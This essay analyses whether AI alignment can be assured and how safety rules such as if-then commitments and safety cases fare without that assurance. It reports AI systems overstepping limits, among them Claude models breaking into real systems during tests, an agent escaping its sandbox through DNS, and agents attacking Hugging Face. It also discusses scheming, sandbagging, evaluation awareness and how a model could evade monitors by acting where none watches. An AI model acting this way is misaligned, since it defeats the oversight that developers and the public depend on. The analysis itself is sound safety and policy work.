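In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind makes an argument from inability for its Gemini models. The researchers tested for two abilities that they consider prerequisites for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. Situational awareness is the ability of a model to work out the circumstances it is running in and use them, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. A model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in real use.

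Testing whether a model is able to deceive its testers has an advantage over most tests of alignment, because a model needs some of the abilities being tested to fake a low score. If a model is clearly too weak to recognise a test and deceive the testers, its failure is probably genuine. This argument is less reliable near the threshold, where a model might be just capable enough to hide its abilities. It will also eventually stop applying if developers keep making models more capable.

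Better alignment may not reduce the overall risk. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its best-aligned model, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts Anthropic's explanation, which compares the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places, which can cancel out the extra care.

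### Arguments from undecidability

Most of the formal support for the claim that nobody can assure alignment at any level of capability comes from the theory of computation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people will be unable to fully verify or control advanced AI. He and others appeal to Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

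No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain forbidden command. Suppose one could. Take a program that sends no commands, and add an instruction at the end to send the forbidden one. The new program sends it if and only if the original program eventually stops, so the checker would also reveal whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

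*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. The theorem covers only what a program does, so a checker can still easily decide facts about how the program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. The paper also invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system rich enough to reason about an AGI includes ordinary arithmetic, so it leaves some true statements unprovable.

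Neither theorem shows that any particular AI system is unverifiable. Rice's theorem is about a checker that must handle every program, including programs written to defeat it, whereas a developer needs to verify only the system it plans to run. A more limited checker could return "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise, and developers could run only the systems that pass. Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, but not that "this model is safe" is one of them.

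Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result for arbitrary models but conclude that developers can build an endless variety of provably aligned systems by combining a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They want alignment to come from a system's architecture instead of being added to a finished model. They would also require every system to reach a final state within a finite number of steps, which removes the difficulty that Turing identified.

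Today's language models already have something like this last property, since they perform a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and accept a limited amount of text. In principle, somebody could check a model's response to every possible input. But if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could check them all in practice.

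The constructive reply is hard to apply to frontier models because developers do not build them out of verified parts. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody knows how to prove much about the result. A company that restricted itself to verifiable systems would currently have to give up most of what makes frontier AI useful. To prove anything about alignment, it would also need a mathematical definition of alignment, and Melo and colleagues treat capturing human values in a function as a separate problem. Undecidability therefore rules out a universal alignment checker, but it only weakly supports the claim that nobody can ever assure the alignment of any system.

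### What machine-checked proofs can establish

AI systems became much better in 2026 at writing machine-checked proofs, including proofs that ordinary software has certain security properties. Such proofs used to take experts years. This progress strengthens the reply to Yampolskiy in one respect, because using only verified software now takes far less work.

The proofs are about properties that people can state exactly, such as that a program never reads memory outside the area reserved for it. "The model does what its users intend" is not an exact statement. Proofs about ordinary software can also use the structure that people designed into it, which a neural network's weights lack.

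Machine-checked proofs could still considerably strengthen arguments from control. A developer might prove that a sandbox never passes a message to the outside network, or that no program inside it can switch off the monitoring system. But such a proof covers only what is included in the description of the system. OpenAI's agent escaped through DNS in September, and a proof that left out DNS would not have prevented that.

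People could also demand proofs from an AI system they do not trust. If the system writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, people need to trust only the specification and the small program that checks the proof, so they can use the result even if the system is misaligned. This does not work for advice on company strategy or for most scientific research, where nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer.

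### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies will probably not have time to produce a high-assurance safety case, one that shows the existential risk from their AI to be very low. He gave a company less than a 20 percent chance of producing one if, within four years, it built the first AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely.

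He suggested limiting total risk to 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. He guessed that, at this level, going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, and he had some sympathy for a limit of 1 percent. Even 0.25 percent is extremely lenient by the standards of other industries.

One obstacle he identified is theft. The company would probably need security good enough to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, which he thought no AI company was likely to achieve in four years. A company could therefore fail to make the safety case even if its model were perfectly aligned.

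The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt imagined that all the evidence turns out well: the model's architecture makes scheming difficult, experiments on deliberately misaligned models are reassuring, and the model behaves well. He gave this perhaps a 15 percent chance. Even then, he expected to put the chance that the model was scheming at about 3 percent.

To get from there to 0.25 percent, the company needs more evidence, and odds are the easiest way to calculate how much. A 3.2 percent chance of scheming means odds of about 30 to 1 against it, while 0.25 percent means odds of 399 to 1. The further evidence must therefore favour safety by

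399 ÷ 30 ≈ 13 to 1.

The company must find evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. This ratio varies widely with the starting estimate and the limit.

| Chance of scheming before the further evidence | To reach 0.25% | To reach 1% | To reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 to 1 | Already met | Already met |
| 3.2% | 13 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Already met |
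| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 399 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

Thinking a model is probably fine is very different from being able to show it. As the 20 percent row shows, someone who is 80 percent sure that a model is not scheming still needs evidence of 100 to 1 to meet Greenblatt's limit.

The company could also reduce the risk through control measures that would usually stop a scheming model from doing catastrophic harm. Greenblatt thought there was about a 40 percent chance that control could not feasibly cut the risk tenfold, at least without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25 percent chance that it could not even cut it fourfold. A tenfold cut would lower the risk from 3.2 percent to 0.32 percent, which is still slightly above the limit.

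AI systems might speed up safety work. Greenblatt optimistically assumed one year in which AI triples the pace of research and another in which it makes research ten times faster. The first adds two years' worth of work and the second adds nine. If delays and other difficulties waste half of this, the gain is roughly six years. But most of that gain comes from the systems that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

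The weakest part of the calculation is the 3 percent, which is a judgment about evidence that nobody had yet collected. The calculation also treats every scheming model as a catastrophe unless the company has a separate argument that it can control the model, although some schemers would presumably fail anyway. Even so, it is a strong argument against assuming that a high-assurance safety case will be ready in time, because so much would have to go well at once. It does not show that assurance is impossible. Greenblatt thought that AI better than any human expert could speed up later safety work enormously, if people had first assured that AI's safety.

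### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that current models are safe. It is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as they stood on July 15. Model 2 is slightly more capable overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

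Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could help later misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments.

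The report divides misalignment into what Anthropic knows about and what it does not. It then splits unknown misalignment into pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

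Eight claims then support the conclusion that the total is small.

| | Claim | Anthropic's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | The models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
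| 6 | Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The company argues that its models are bad at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Much of the rest of its case depends on this argument from inability. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains that many of the later claims treat a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden it.

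For example, Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker findings. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests on these two models each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave and its review of how it trained the two models each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

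Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance of pervasive misalignment before considering any of this, and that each finding favours safety by 3 to 1. If the findings are independent, together they favour it by 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned model could conceal itself from all four checks. The chance of seeing such reassuring results from a misaligned model, relative to an aligned one, is then

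0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 1 = 1/9.

The same findings now favour safety by only 9 to 1, and the chance of pervasive misalignment is 2.7 percent. More checks that the model could also evade would never raise the ratio above 10 to 1. Greenblatt's calculation requires a ratio of 13 to 1, which Anthropic could get from such checks only if the chance of successful concealment were below 8 percent.

Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1 percent chance of such misalignment, "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the model would otherwise be certain to cause one. The remaining risk would be 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent, which is above Greenblatt's limit. Anthropic might have meant a lower risk, but without numbers nobody can tell whether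 the report meets a standard like his.

For most reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic relies on detecting at least one of many attempts by a harmful model. It expects monitors to cover many of these attempts and notice at least one, and staff to then respond. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20. The chance falls to 10 percent if the model tries only once, and may be close to zero if the model acts only where it expects no monitor. The argument therefore also depends on the models being bad at concealment.

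Anthropic lists four limitations:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The first of these concessions would undermine most of the argument, and a sudden change with scale would make experience with earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

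### Whether the case holds up

Anthropic raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. The models may therefore have believed that the targets were not real, which makes the incidents weaker evidence of misalignment.

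These cases are better evidence about detection. Anthropic found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The broader search is reassuring, but for about seven months nobody at Anthropic had noticed that one of its models had broken into a real system.

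In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something subtler, given that it overlooked these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but will become less so over time. He is more critical of the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the context could simply be that a model is confident nobody is testing it. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but notes that none of these ratings has a strict definition.

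The claims at the end of the chain have weaker support. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's argument that its eight routes are sufficient is essentially that the company did its best to think of others. For engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might tamper with a model for a lesser purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

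Outsiders have not been able to check much of the underlying evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The misalignment section therefore provides assurance mainly to people who already trust Anthropic's account of its own tests.

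### Whether research can keep up with capability

Many alignment researchers expect assurance to improve. Engineers make safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but critics object that these are poor models for AI because an AI system, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Optimists reply that people currently lack the skill to deal with this problem. Much of alignment research aims to train models that do not work against their developers, or to detect reliably when a model does. If either effort succeeded, an ordinary safety case might become possible.

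One promising approach is to train models to be misaligned in known ways and test whether auditors who have not been told how can find the misalignment. Another is to look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, which may be harder to fake than its behaviour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that anyone would fully reverse-engineer such models within four years, but plausible that simpler methods could reduce the risk considerably. It is hard to know whether a method that exposes an artificially misaligned model would also expose one whose misalignment arose naturally.

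Anthropic's optimism is fairly narrow. In April, it wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it saw an achievable path to significant improvement on the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview. Three days later, it amended the text to clarify that it meant failures similar to those, not all future alignment risks. One critic doubted that anyone has a path that would keep the risk low if AI advances as quickly as Anthropic expects.

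Anthropic's risk ratings have so far risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. By April 2026 Anthropic considered the risk very low but higher than for previous models, and by August it rated the risk low. Mowshowitz notes that the August report also revised the rating for February from "very low" to "low", so part of the rise comes from Anthropic correcting its earlier judgment. Anthropic's methods may well have improved throughout this period, but not enough to offset the models' greater capability and the bad news from the incidents.

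This pattern gives some support to the claim that nobody can assure alignment above a certain level of capability, but a year of ratings from one company cannot show whether such a ceiling exists or where it is. Mowshowitz suggests that trouble may come as models improve, because a model that understands the consequences of being caught may avoid a harmful strategy until it is likely to succeed. Its good behaviour could therefore continue well after it becomes able to do harm. If there is a ceiling, it could rise. Researchers who can reliably assure the alignment of today's models could use them to study slightly stronger ones, then use those to study the next generation, as long as each step is small enough for the previous generation to check.

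## Whether the rules still bind without assurance

Without assured alignment, a middle rule may turn into a ban, depending on what the rule requires and what companies do when they cannot meet it.

### The collapse argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A middle rule permits a model with capability C only if the developer has safeguard S in place.
2. Above some level of capability, S includes assurance that the model is aligned.
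3. Developers cannot obtain that assurance.

If all three are true, the rule permits no model above that level. For such models, it requires the same thing as the strict precaution the Wingspread participants wanted.

A company might train a model that can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. Under its rule, the company may use such a model only if it can show with 99 percent confidence that the model is not scheming. If its auditors study the model for months and put the chance of scheming at 5 percent, the company has to leave the model switched off until somebody finds better evidence.

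Better evidence may be hard to find. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and may also be good at deception. It recommends that developers then carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

The premise about safeguards is the easiest to dispute. A developer could comply with Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, for example, by showing that its safeguards would stop a misaligned model. This becomes harder as models become more capable. The premise is therefore false for weak models, and becomes true only if models reach a point where every other argument fails.

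The argument works even if people eventually learn to assure alignment, as long as they cannot do so before the research model is ready. In that case, though, the ban is temporary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint on the grounds that safety progress takes time. A ban would provide some of that time, so it could help produce the evidence needed to lift it.

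A middle rule that has turned into a ban still differs from strict precaution because it permits weaker models and sets out what developers would have to show. Setting out those requirements helps little if nobody can ever assure alignment above a certain level of capability.

Some early supporters of if-then commitments saw this problem coming. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* that if transformative AI arrived within a few years, sufficient protection in time would not be realistic, and that even decades might not be enough. He added that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Yet he explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. On this view, it is not very surprising that companies do not follow their rules all the way to a ban.

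### Two ways out

A company that does not want to leave its research model switched off can change the rule, either by weakening S to something it can achieve or by raising C so that the model no longer triggers the rule.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened S by giving up its promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the more flexible new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens.

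Weakening S is reasonable if the new safeguard reduces the risk as much as the old one was meant to. The company in the example wanted 99 percent confidence because it assumed that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe. If it can show that containment would fail against such a model only one time in ten, the risk is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 percent,

which is lower than the 1 percent it had been prepared to accept. The company has stopped trying to assure alignment but has kept the purpose of the rule. If containment would fail six times in ten, the risk is 3 percent, and the company has simply accepted more danger.

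If S is weakened to a requirement that no model could fail, the rule can no longer stop any model. Requiring a company to assess a model's alignment and publish the results is useful to the public, but the company can comply whatever it finds, so the rule can stop a model only if it also requires the model to pass. Most of what Anthropic itself plans to do at its research threshold is work it can do regardless of the results, such as assessing alignment and keeping records, while the industry recommendations are standards that a model could fail.

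A requirement can also become weaker while its wording stays the same. If a company must make "a strong argument" for safety, one reviewer might want 99 percent confidence and another might accept 80. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, which is one reason it would prefer that third parties judge the arguments.

Raising C is reasonable if people have learned that models at the old level are less dangerous than they thought, or if the old wording covers harmless cases. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds for its revisions. But if models gain 14 points a year on some scale and the company raises its threshold by 14 points a year, no model ever reaches it, even if each revision seems sensible by itself. One safeguard is to require the company to forecast, with every revision, when its models will reach the new threshold, so that people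 can see whether that date keeps getting later.

A threshold can also be too high to be useful even if a model eventually crosses it. Suppose the company changes its rule to apply only once a model has replaced all its researchers for a year, rather than when a model could replace them. By the time the rule applies, the model will have spent a year building its successors and possibly the tests the company uses to judge them. C therefore has to stay below the level at which a model could defeat the safeguards the rule requires.

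### What happens to each rule

Proportionality still applies without assurance of alignment, because a regulator can compare costs and risks using the auditors' 5 percent. Uncertainty about alignment makes severe measures easier to justify. Under the EU's necessity test, a ban on using the research model is unnecessary only if a milder measure would be equally effective, and a company that cannot show what its model would do will find it hard to show that monitoring would work as well as a ban. But proportionality does not guarantee protection. Anthropic has replaced a fixed limit with a promise to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it makes that judgment while earning money from the models.

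A reversibility requirement becomes a ban on some uses of the research model but permits others. The company could let the model work on a mathematical problem in isolation, check its proof with separate software and then delete the model. It could not safely let the model write its successor's training code, because faulty code can be replaced only if somebody notices the problem. For this reason, Anthropic's policy generally equates irreversible sabotage with sabotage that goes unnoticed. The company can therefore undo the model's work only to the extent that people can check it.

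Staged deployment fails in a less obvious way. Suppose 100 employees use the research model for three months without incident. If a scheming model would have a 90 percent chance of behaving well throughout, the trial lowers the estimated chance of scheming only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require a trial with about an 81 percent chance of exposing a scheming model, and few people would expect that if the model could tell it was being tested. Staging would still reveal misuse and ordinary defects, but a company that widened access because nothing had gone wrong would be relying on evidence that a scheming model could easily produce. If the company instead required assured alignment before the first stage at which a failure could be catastrophic, the rule would in effect ban deployment at that stage.

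If-then commitments fit the collapse argument most closely, because they state C and S explicitly and include delay as the fallback. A company with such a commitment that cannot assure alignment has to either stop or change the commitment. Even if the part about alignment has collapsed, the commitment can still bind for dangers that do not depend on alignment. For example, a company can test whether its filters keep terrorists from getting help with a weapon, and can strengthen the filters if they fail.

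Whether a measured threshold still binds without assurance depends on what it triggers. A limit on training compute that forbids larger runs still binds, because nobody has to judge alignment to apply it. A capability threshold that triggers further safeguards works only as well as those safeguards. A risk threshold usually amounts to a ban in practice. For example, if a company may not exceed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and its auditors cannot rule out a 5 percent chance of scheming, other safeguards have to reduce the risk by a factor of 500.

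### Fifty small risks

Suppose better monitoring eventually brings the chance that the research model causes a catastrophe down to 1 percent. The company considers this acceptable and goes ahead. It then has to make the same decision about the next model, and the one after that. If it takes 50 such steps, each with a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5 percent.

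Every decision complied with the limit, but the company had little more than a 60 percent chance of getting through all 50 steps. A company that trains five models a year and reviews each one before research use, staff use and release takes 15 steps a year, so it reaches 50 in a little over three years.

The calculation assumes that each step carries a new 1 percent risk even if all the earlier steps went well. But if the only danger is a flaw in the company's training method that would cause a catastrophe at the first step or never, the total stays at 1 percent. If half of the first step's risk comes from such a flaw and the other half recurs at every step, the total is about 23 percent. A record of safe steps is less reassuring when each model is more capable than the last, because a flaw that was harmless in weaker models may become dangerous in stronger ones.

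A limit on total risk avoids this accumulation. The table shows how many steps such a limit would allow if each carried a 1 percent risk, and how safe each step would have to be for the company to take 50 of them.

| Limit on total risk | Number of 1% steps allowed | Highest risk per step if there are 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | None | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 in 980 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 480 |

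The top row is the limit Greenblatt suggested for a company's whole lifetime. A total limit is also harder to evade. Under a limit of 1 percent per step, a company could split a release with a 4 percent risk into four smaller releases that each comply, though the total risk would hardly change. Under a total limit, the company gains nothing by splitting the release, and it has a reason to save its allowance for the models that matter most.

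However, somebody has to track the total risk. If four companies each stay within a total limit of 5 percent, their combined risk could reach 18.5 percent, so the limit would have to cover the whole industry. Companies would then argue about how to share it, and the fastest might use up most of it first. Current risk reports do not address accumulation well, because they assess a company's models as of a particular date. If Anthropic published a report every three months and the risk during each period was 0.5 percent, the total risk over ten years would be 18 percent, but readers might see only a series of low ratings.

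A limit on total risk also strengthens the collapse argument, because a company that cannot show 99 percent confidence in one model cannot show 99.98 percent confidence in each of 50. A limit on each step is easier to meet mainly because it does not count the risk that accumulates across steps.

### Westover's case against waiting for safety cases

Alek Westover, one of the AI Futures Project writers who analysed the perplexity limit, thinks a rule requiring safety cases would fail in the opposite direction, by letting dangerous models through. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (November 30, 2026) considers a rule under which, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their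 concerns.

Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. On a strict reading, the auditors would then reject every such model. Westover expects them to fall back on unprincipled judgments instead, which will be confusing and controversial. There will also be great pressure to continue, and the likely result is that companies go on taking the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval".

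In the example, one auditor might put the chance of scheming at 2 percent and another at 15. Neither can prove the other wrong. The company points out that it has added more monitoring, that the model has done nothing alarming and that a competitor is about to release something similar. The auditors approve the model for limited use, and the limits are looser by the next review. None of them has to be corrupt for this to happen. Westover worries that assessments will not produce strong positive evidence of danger even when the danger is great, so those who want to stop will rarely have decisive evidence.

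There is no agreed method for AI safety cases. If people cannot write down what a good one looks like, they cannot easily put it into a law or an industry standard. Auditors or regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover would object to the rule even if the assessments were perfect. He imagines a magic box that can tell whether deploying a model in a certain way would directly cause harm, and gives several reasons not to rely on it alone:

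- Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, from a company that had decided not to deploy it.
- A company that waits until it is near the danger may not be able to stop as quickly as it expected, like a driver who brakes just before a cliff.
- Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that pays the cost of slowing down now shows that it is serious.
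- A pause that begins without much warning may leave too little time for an international agreement.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models or giving them risky tests, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

Some of these objections apply only to rules about deployment. The law Amodei proposes would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, so their decisions would take theft and internal use into account. But it would not make the judgments more principled, so Westover's main argument applies to Amodei's proposal too.

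Westover wants governments to start slowing AI research immediately, without waiting for a mature science of risk assessment, and then to attempt an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. He would still have decision makers use risk assessment as one input to a broader judgment about the pace of development. His ideal is a competent organisation that makes this judgment continuously, but he considers that infeasible to agree on or legislate.

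### What a safety case can do without assured alignment

One reply to Westover is that a safety case can rest on inability, containment or outside defences instead of alignment. Westover's claim is about models capable enough to be dangerous, so inability is only a limited answer to it. But a model may be dangerous in only some respects. One that could help an expert design a weapon may be unable to run a secret operation of its own, and a developer could combine evidence of that inability with strong protection against misuse.

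Containment can support a safety case for a dangerous model, but it becomes less effective as the company makes more use of the model. The research model is easiest to contain when it receives a narrow question and returns an answer that people can check. But it is valuable to the company mostly because it could run a research programme, making thousands of decisions that nobody has time to check. The company might therefore have a good safety case for using it as a consultant long before it had one for replacing its staff with it. A rule that permitted only the narrow use would still bind, because the company would want to do more.

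Outside defences reduce the damage if both alignment and containment fail. If hospitals, banks and power companies have repaired the flaws in their software, an escaped model can do less harm. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. But no single company controls these defences or can promise they will be ready. They also tend to protect against particular kinds of attack, and a very capable model might find another.

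A second reply is that an imperfect review still stops some models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on the tests it had, without a mature science of risk assessment. A review that stops 30 of every 100 dangerous models is worth having if nobody would otherwise have stopped any of them.

The value of a weak review depends on what people would do without it. Suppose cautious staff, customers and regulators would have stopped 20 of those 100 models themselves, but leave the decision to the auditors once there is an official review. A review that stops 30 then prevents ten more dangerous deployments, while one that stops only 15 allows five more. The second outcome is the main danger in Westover's stamp of approval. Governments could reduce it by treating a failed review as a reason to stop a model but not a passed one as proof of safety, and by keeping other limits in place. Westover's argument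 is much stronger against a safety case that replaces every other precaution than against one added to them.

Westover accepts that refusal also has costs. A pause that lasts too long could allow an adversary to build powerful AI first, and would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei gives these costs more weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and argues that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

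Grace takes nearly the opposite view, that the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near 5 percent, the size of the loss supports her, at least where refusal lowers the risk. But if one company's refusal mainly helps a less careful competitor, the danger remains and only the benefits are lost. The downsides of refusal are therefore a good reason to care about who else is building AI, but they do not make a weak safety case strong. A company that goes ahead because stopping would be worse should say so, instead of declaring that its model has met the standard.

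### Amodei's promise to stop

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that people cannot build AI safely. This would be an important commitment if it could bind the company. Whether it could do so depends on what evidence would change the company's mind and who would assess it.

The belief in question is only that building AI safely is possible. Someone could hold it while thinking that doing so would take 20 more years of research and that no company is close today. The promise would not require Anthropic to stop in that case, even though going ahead would be reckless.

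Accidents are unlikely to refute the belief either. Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". If so, a disaster at one company shows that the company made bad choices, and others can hope to make better ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the larger claim without really arguing for it. He also thinks Amodei has to hold this view, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to influence its competitors.

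Evidence has changed Amodei's mind about the pace of development. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But he stated explicitly that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress. The evidence that would make Anthropic stop must therefore be considerably worse, or of a different kind.

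Like the proactionary principle, the promise puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. Anthropic continues by default and stops if it becomes persuaded that safe AI is impossible. The company in the example waits by default and continues once it is 99 percent confident in the model. The difference is greatest when the evidence is mixed. Someone who is 60 percent sure that people can build AI safely still believes it, and could keep the promise while accepting a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

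Amodei could make the promise testable by saying in advance what would count against his belief. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so if Anthropic gets that time and its estimates of misalignment risk keep rising, he should become less confident. He should also become less confident if auditors repeatedly fail to find misalignment that researchers have planted in the strongest models, or if a model passes every check and the company later catches it committing serious sabotage.

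None of these results would prove that safe AI is impossible, so Amodei would also have to say how much doubt is enough. Suppose he is 90 percent confident now and sees a result that is four times as likely if AI cannot be built safely as if it can. His confidence should fall to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 69 percent.

A second, independent result of the same strength would lower it to 36 percent. Under the literal wording, Anthropic would continue after the first result and stop after the second. A company with a stricter standard would have stopped after the first, or might never have started.

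The evidence is also likely to be ambiguous, and Irving notes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. He was discussing promises to pause if other companies do, but the difficulty here is much the same, because a company can always wait for one more test.

Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve that decision only when it rests largely on comparisons with competitors. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no power to stop anything. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not examine the substance of its decisions.

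The trust is also less independent than it may appear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus for the company's share sale. He reports that the founders hold a special share that lets them largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By the company's own account, then, the people who would have to decide that AI cannot be built safely would be accepting that loss.

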